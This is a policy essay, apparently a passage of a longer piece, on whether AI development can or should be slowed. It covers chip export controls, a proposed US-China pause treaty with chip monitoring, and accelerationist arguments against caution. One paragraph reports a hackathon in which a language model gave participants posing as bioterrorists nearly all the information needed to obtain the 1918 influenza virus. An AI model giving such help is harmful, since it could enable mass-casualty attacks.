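The United States deliberately slows AI development in China by restricting the chips that China can buy. In November 2026 it tightened those limits again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions count as slowing AI by Grace's broad definition, although their purpose is to win a race. They also make it hard to argue that governments have no means of slowing AI development when they want to.

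### A pause with China

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander imagines a supporter who proposes a pause that would bind both the United States and China. The opponent keeps replying that China would win if the United States paused alone, even after the supporter explains that the pause would be mutual.

Several readers called the opponent a straw man, and the supporter does raise all the serious objections on the opponent's behalf and then answer them. Alexander also says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. That is a fair description of the main campaigners, who ask for a treaty that includes China, but Grace suggests that America slow down alone.

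The serious objections are that China would refuse a deal, or would sign one and then cheat. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's attempt to answer both. The project assumes that neither side trusts the other, and designs the deal to work even if both try to break it.

Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and all of them are in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. The two governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that they did. The governments would then find the existing chips, most of which are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide. Sales records would lead to most of the others. The forecasters think this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would then move to data centres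 that both countries could monitor. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander says it could be ready in one or two years.

China or the United States could then still have perhaps 1.5 per cent of its chips in a secret programme. The forecasters calculate that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. If they are right, the deal is worth having for about that long. If they have underestimated how quickly algorithms improve, the project would need less time. Inspectors can't help at all once someone can train a dangerous system on the sort of computers a university owns.

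Under Plan A, the two countries let AI advance up to a shared limit that they raise together, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human minds, and use those systems to work on alignment. The forecasters expect any such treaty to collapse eventually, so they want to finish that work first. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within a few years, so Beijing could reasonably wonder whether the United States would be the one to break an AI treaty.

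Alexander argues that China would agree to a pause because it is losing the AI race and an enforced tie is better than second place. Chinese leaders also have their own worries about losing control of AI. This is a good argument about China, but it makes American agreement harder to explain, since the United States would be giving up first place. If the pause left chip factories alone, China could also use it to catch up. An American president would have to fear AI itself more than a Chinese lead, and Donald Trump doesn't appear to.

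In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government uses "AI". Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

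In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American companies needed to stay ahead.

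None of this commits either country to slow down. But in public, at least, China is asking for more cooperation on safety, which fits badly with the usual account that only China keeps America from being careful. Xi may be asking because China is behind. He might also refuse inspectors, but offering to send them would be an easy way to find out.

### Keeping quiet about a pause

Some people in AI policy privately want a pause but don't say so, because they think a pause has no chance and that calling for one would make them look extreme. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, attacked this habit in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), arguing that hiding support for a pause because it seems infeasible helps to keep it infeasible.

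A made-up example shows how this could happen. A hundred officials all privately favour a pause, but each will say so only after ten others have, so nobody speaks. A journalist who asks around finds no support and accurately reports that a pause has no chance this year. If any ten officials had spoken first, the other ninety would have followed. Each official was right that a pause was not feasible, but only because the others had made the same judgement.

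The best reply is that nobody knows in advance whether there are a hundred such officials or eight. If there are only eight, they will speak up, win no followers and lose whatever influence they had. An adviser whom ministers regard as moderate may be able to get an incident-reporting law passed, and that law might later produce evidence that changes people's minds about a pause. If too few others joined, an adviser who spoke up would give up that chance for a symbolic act.

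This is a decent defence of choosing which policy to campaign for. It doesn't excuse an adviser who wants a pause but, when a minister asks about it, says that no serious person wants one.

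## The charge turned against caution about AI

Grace accused people who feared AI of giving up too early on slowing it. Accelerationists make nearly the reverse complaint, that people who want to slow AI are timid because they respond to the most useful invention in history with a list of worries.

Accelerationists usually make this charge in other words. They call someone who expects AI to end badly a "doomer", and someone who wants it to slow down a "decel", short for decelerationist. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long weekly surveys of AI news, prefers "the worried", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. "Cheems" would add the claim that the person reached their view by reflex, so it wouldn't fit a doomer whose view came from ten years of work on the question.

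In his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. He also called the precautionary principle an enemy. That principle holds that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe.

### From housing to AI

The accusation came easily to people who had spent years arguing against caution in other fields. Driver, for example, co-wrote a 2024 post on how to speed up new nuclear power. In *Rediscovering British Progress*, Willemyns and Lawrence call British institutions "quietly addicted to caution". Graduates become accountants instead of starting companies, and households leave their savings in the bank. The average family has 19 per cent less, or just under £7,000 less, than it would if growth had stayed on its pre-2008 path.

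Willemyns and Lawrence blame more than caution for this, and their complaint isn't about AI safety. But a reader who agrees with them may well think that someone proposing a pause in AI has the same reflexive "can't do" attitude as people who raise objections at planning meetings.

The two camps also have a common background. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good and has long worried about AI. In Collier and Crawford's *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Clara Collier says that it and progress studies both have roots among "California techies crossed with wonky economists", and that people in both like writing very detailed blog posts. A word that appears in one group's posts will probably soon appear in the other's.

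Jason Crawford, the other participant in that conversation, writes about progress and strongly supports growth. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, published by The Roots of Progress in November 2023, he says he loves the vibe of effective accelerationism but can't find much in it besides vibes and memes. He argues that "safety is a part of progress" and recommends an attitude called solutionism: "problems are real but we can solve them."

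Crawford doesn't want a pause, though. In the same newsletter, Crawford repeats someone's complaint that people want to stop a major technology on the basis of "pseudo-science". Crawford says that safety issues are serious, but that the complaint sums up Crawford's view of calls to slow or pause AI. The charge of pseudo-science is ruder than "cheems" but easier to answer, because it is about evidence.

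The newsletter itself reports a hackathon whose participants pretended to be bioterrorists and asked two language models how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. One model gave some of them nearly all the information they needed. This is evidence about what people might do with AI, but it shows little about whether AI would turn on its makers.

### One dial for everything

The economics podcast EconTalk (2023) interviewed Mowshowitz that June about the "dial of progress". He was trying to explain why Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he considers excellent thinkers, had made such poor arguments about the dangers of AI. He guessed that they thought public debate couldn't handle nuance.

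On this view, society has a single dial that sets how freely people can build houses, power stations and AI systems without asking permission. Someone who warns about AI turns it down for everything, even if they strongly support nuclear power. Anyone who wants more houses should therefore support AI too, regardless of whether each argument is sound.

Cowen had said something similar about covid. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson wanted to let small groups infect themselves deliberately and then isolate. Cowen replied that in practice this would mean letting the virus spread unchecked, because governments can send only "a very blunt set of messages".

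Mowshowitz thinks the theory is partly true, but he points out that people gradually learned to treat masks, surfaces, the outdoors and singing differently. He credits those who kept supporting the sensible version of a rule while opposing the silly one.

Crawford's newsletter contains more evidence that a country can become less cautious about some things while becoming more cautious about others. In autumn 2023 the governor of Illinois said he would sign a bill lifting the state's ban on new nuclear reactors, and Milwaukee proposed letting people build small blocks of flats without special approval. At about the same time, the Biden administration ordered developers of the largest AI models to report on their training, an order that Donald Trump later revoked.

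Mowshowitz wants nearly everything to go faster. If he had to choose one speed for all progress, including AI, he would choose the fastest possible, knowing that AI might then kill everyone, because he thinks a more prosperous society would make better decisions, including about AI. If AI's speed could be set separately, he would expect progress elsewhere to make people more willing to be careful with AI. His *Housing Roundup #7* applies this to housing, arguing that people who could picture a good future would think better about AI. It borrows the phrase "housing theory of everything" from an essay co-written by Bowman, who is credited with the term "cheems mindset".

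Mowshowitz has also proposed a trade in which people worried about AI would campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine. In return, progress advocates would put more of their effort into those causes too, and politely decline to discuss extinction instead of making bad arguments about it.

The single-dial theory should bother anyone who dislikes cheems mindset. According to the theory, a narrow exception for dangerous AI would be best, but nobody could ever get one, so there is no point in trying. This may be a considered judgement about feasibility, since legislatures often turn careful proposals into blunter ones, but people who want to slow AI can make such judgements too.

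### The argument in three steps

As an argument, the accusation goes like this:

1. Looking for reasons not to act is a mistake.
2. People who ask for slower AI are looking for reasons not to act.
3. So they are making that mistake.

The first premise is false as it stands. A fire inspector's job is to look for reasons to keep a building shut. Crawford's newsletter quotes a claim that the United States spends about $300 billion a year on fire safety, followed by "It's worth it." Driver objects only to reflexive refusals.

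With that correction, the second premise must be that people who ask for slower AI decided by reflex. This is surely true of some. Crawford thinks mainstream culture is "steeped in fears about technology", and someone who has disliked every new machine is exercising little judgement in disliking AI.

The charge of cheems mindset doesn't fit Mowshowitz well, because he would speed up almost everything except AI. Someone with a general aversion to action should also be wary of new housing, reactors and drug trials, so it helps to ask what else they would like to slow down. The answer won't reveal reflexive opposition in an illustrator who loves reactors but rejected AI on sight because it threatened their income.

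### Does building AI fit Driver's definition?

Driver's definition covers passing up something with a huge upside and very little downside. Emailing a founder fits that description, but the downside of AI is enormous if it kills everyone. An accelerationist who relies on this part of the definition therefore has to argue that AI will almost certainly not cause extinction.

Critics of caution about AI could instead argue that machines replacing humans wouldn't be a loss. According to Mowshowitz, Hanson expects rapid progress to end with machines replacing biological humans, regards those machines as our descendants, and thinks the alternative is worse. Mowshowitz would call the same outcome human extinction, and a can-do attitude doesn't help decide which of them is right.

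The definition also covers passing up something with high expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a good future with AI is worth 1 and extinction −10. If the risk of extinction is *p*, building AI has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, which is positive when *p* is below about 9 per cent.

The expected value of building AI is +0.23 at Grace's 2022 estimate of about 7 per cent, and −1.09 at her 2023 estimate of 19 per cent. By this calculation, refusing to build AI would have been cheems in 2022 and sensible a year later, even if Grace's general attitude had not changed.

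Someone who wants to slow AI may still want it eventually, so showing that building it now has a positive expected value isn't enough to refute them. Suppose the benefit of AI is worth 1 and a catastrophe would lose 10, and that waiting gives up a tenth of the benefit but cuts the risk from 7 per cent to 5 per cent. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 10, or about 0.36, compared with 0.23 for building at once. Different guesses would reverse this result, as they did when people counted the deaths from a ten-year pause, and calling someone cheems doesn't help decide which guesses to use.

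### Who is proposing to act?

One piece of advice for people with a can't-do attitude is to always do the anti-cheems thing. This works for deciding whether to email a founder, but it is much less useful with AI because it can support opposing projects. An engineer might conclude that they should build a superhuman machine, and a diplomat that they should negotiate a treaty to prevent it from being built. Both projects are extremely ambitious, and many sensible people think each will fail.

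Accelerationists can reply that a diplomat seeking a treaty to slow AI only wants to stop something, like neighbours fighting a housing estate. That's fair, but companies are already building AI, so anyone happy with that doesn't need to do anything. When they insist that a treaty would never work, they are the ones giving reasons for inaction.

Slowing AI can also take ingenuity. In the AI Impacts essay, Grace describes how the physicist Leo Szilárd and others tried to stop nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. Scientists sent papers to journals to prove they had made a discovery first, but asked the journals to delay publication indefinitely. Szilárd also suggested giving funding to scientists who kept quiet, to make up for the credit they would miss.

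Grace suggests that an AI journal could check a result, announce only that it exists, and release the details later. This wouldn't affect a company that already keeps its methods secret. But someone looking for reasons why nothing can happen would be unlikely to suggest it.

Both sides can describe their own plan as the ambitious one, so it is more useful to check whether they judge both plans by the same standard. Someone who believes that real problems can be solved should apply that belief to inspecting Chinese data centres as well as to alignment. An accelerationist who is sure that engineers will make superhuman AI safe, and equally sure that governments could never agree to wait, applies the double standard that Grace complained about. Someone who thinks a treaty is achievable and alignment is hopeless also needs to explain why they judge the two differently.

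People are also bad at predicting what is politically possible. The forum post *saying that it's unfeasible will tend to make it more unfeasible* gives the example of those who said Trump would never be president, although the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given him a 30 per cent chance. Nobody has polling that good for an AI treaty, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction.

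### When caution was the mistake

The best accelerationist argument comes from history. People who delayed nuclear power and new medicines also thought they were being prudent, and the delays did a lot of harm. In his manifesto, Andreessen says that failing to deploy nuclear power widely was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

The American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines gives some idea of the scale. At 500,000 deaths a year, about 15 million people died of strep A during the roughly 30 years the ban was in force. The trials might have failed, and any vaccine would have taken years to reach most of the world. But if earlier trials had led to a vaccine that prevented even a tenth of those deaths, 1.5 million fewer people would have died.

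Grace's evidence helps the accelerationists. To show that restraint is possible, Grace listed technologies that people had held back, but progress writers regard several of those cases as mistakes. Grace's list includes geoengineering, and Crawford's newsletter links to the article "Geoengineering Now!", which says that offsetting each degree of warming would cost less than $10 billion. The list also includes medical research. The newsletter quotes Eli Dourado, whom Crawford recommends on policy, as saying he is tired of waiting for a colour-blindness treatment that scientists had given to monkeys 14 years earlier.

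Grace doesn't claim that all this restraint was wise. She says people commonly slow technologies down for the sake of "even probably-excessive caution", and complains that ethics and data rules accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort on a harmless survey. The list is therefore good evidence that people can slow a technology, but it also gives reason to worry about how well they choose which technologies to slow.

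Grace answers the charge of Luddism by saying that you can refuse one harmful technology without opposing progress. If AGI is highly likely to destroy the world, she argues, leaving it out of your technological utopia is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste (which a Berlin company sold between the wars). Even if opposing all technology is a terrible position, it isn't sensible to welcome every technology either.

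This is a good reply to anyone who thinks you can't support both reactors and a pause. But it doesn't address the history, because it assumes that AGI is highly likely to destroy the world. Opponents of nuclear power could have made the same comparison between reactors and toothpaste. Whether AGI is more like toothpaste or reactors depends on how dangerous it is.

People might lose less from caution about AGI than they did from caution about reactors, partly because they could still have other kinds of AI. Grace thinks narrow systems for medical research might do a lot for longevity, though she notes that others disagree. Crawford's newsletter reports that GraphCast, a DeepMind system that only forecasts the weather, produced the most accurate ten-day forecasts in the world.

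The other reason is that people can correct too much caution. A government that delays a vaccine for 30 years can still approve it, which is too late for those who have died but helps everyone else. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Accelerationists can fairly reply that 30 years is a long time to take to notice a mistake. People who want to slow AI would have a stronger case if they said in advance what evidence would persuade them to speed up again.
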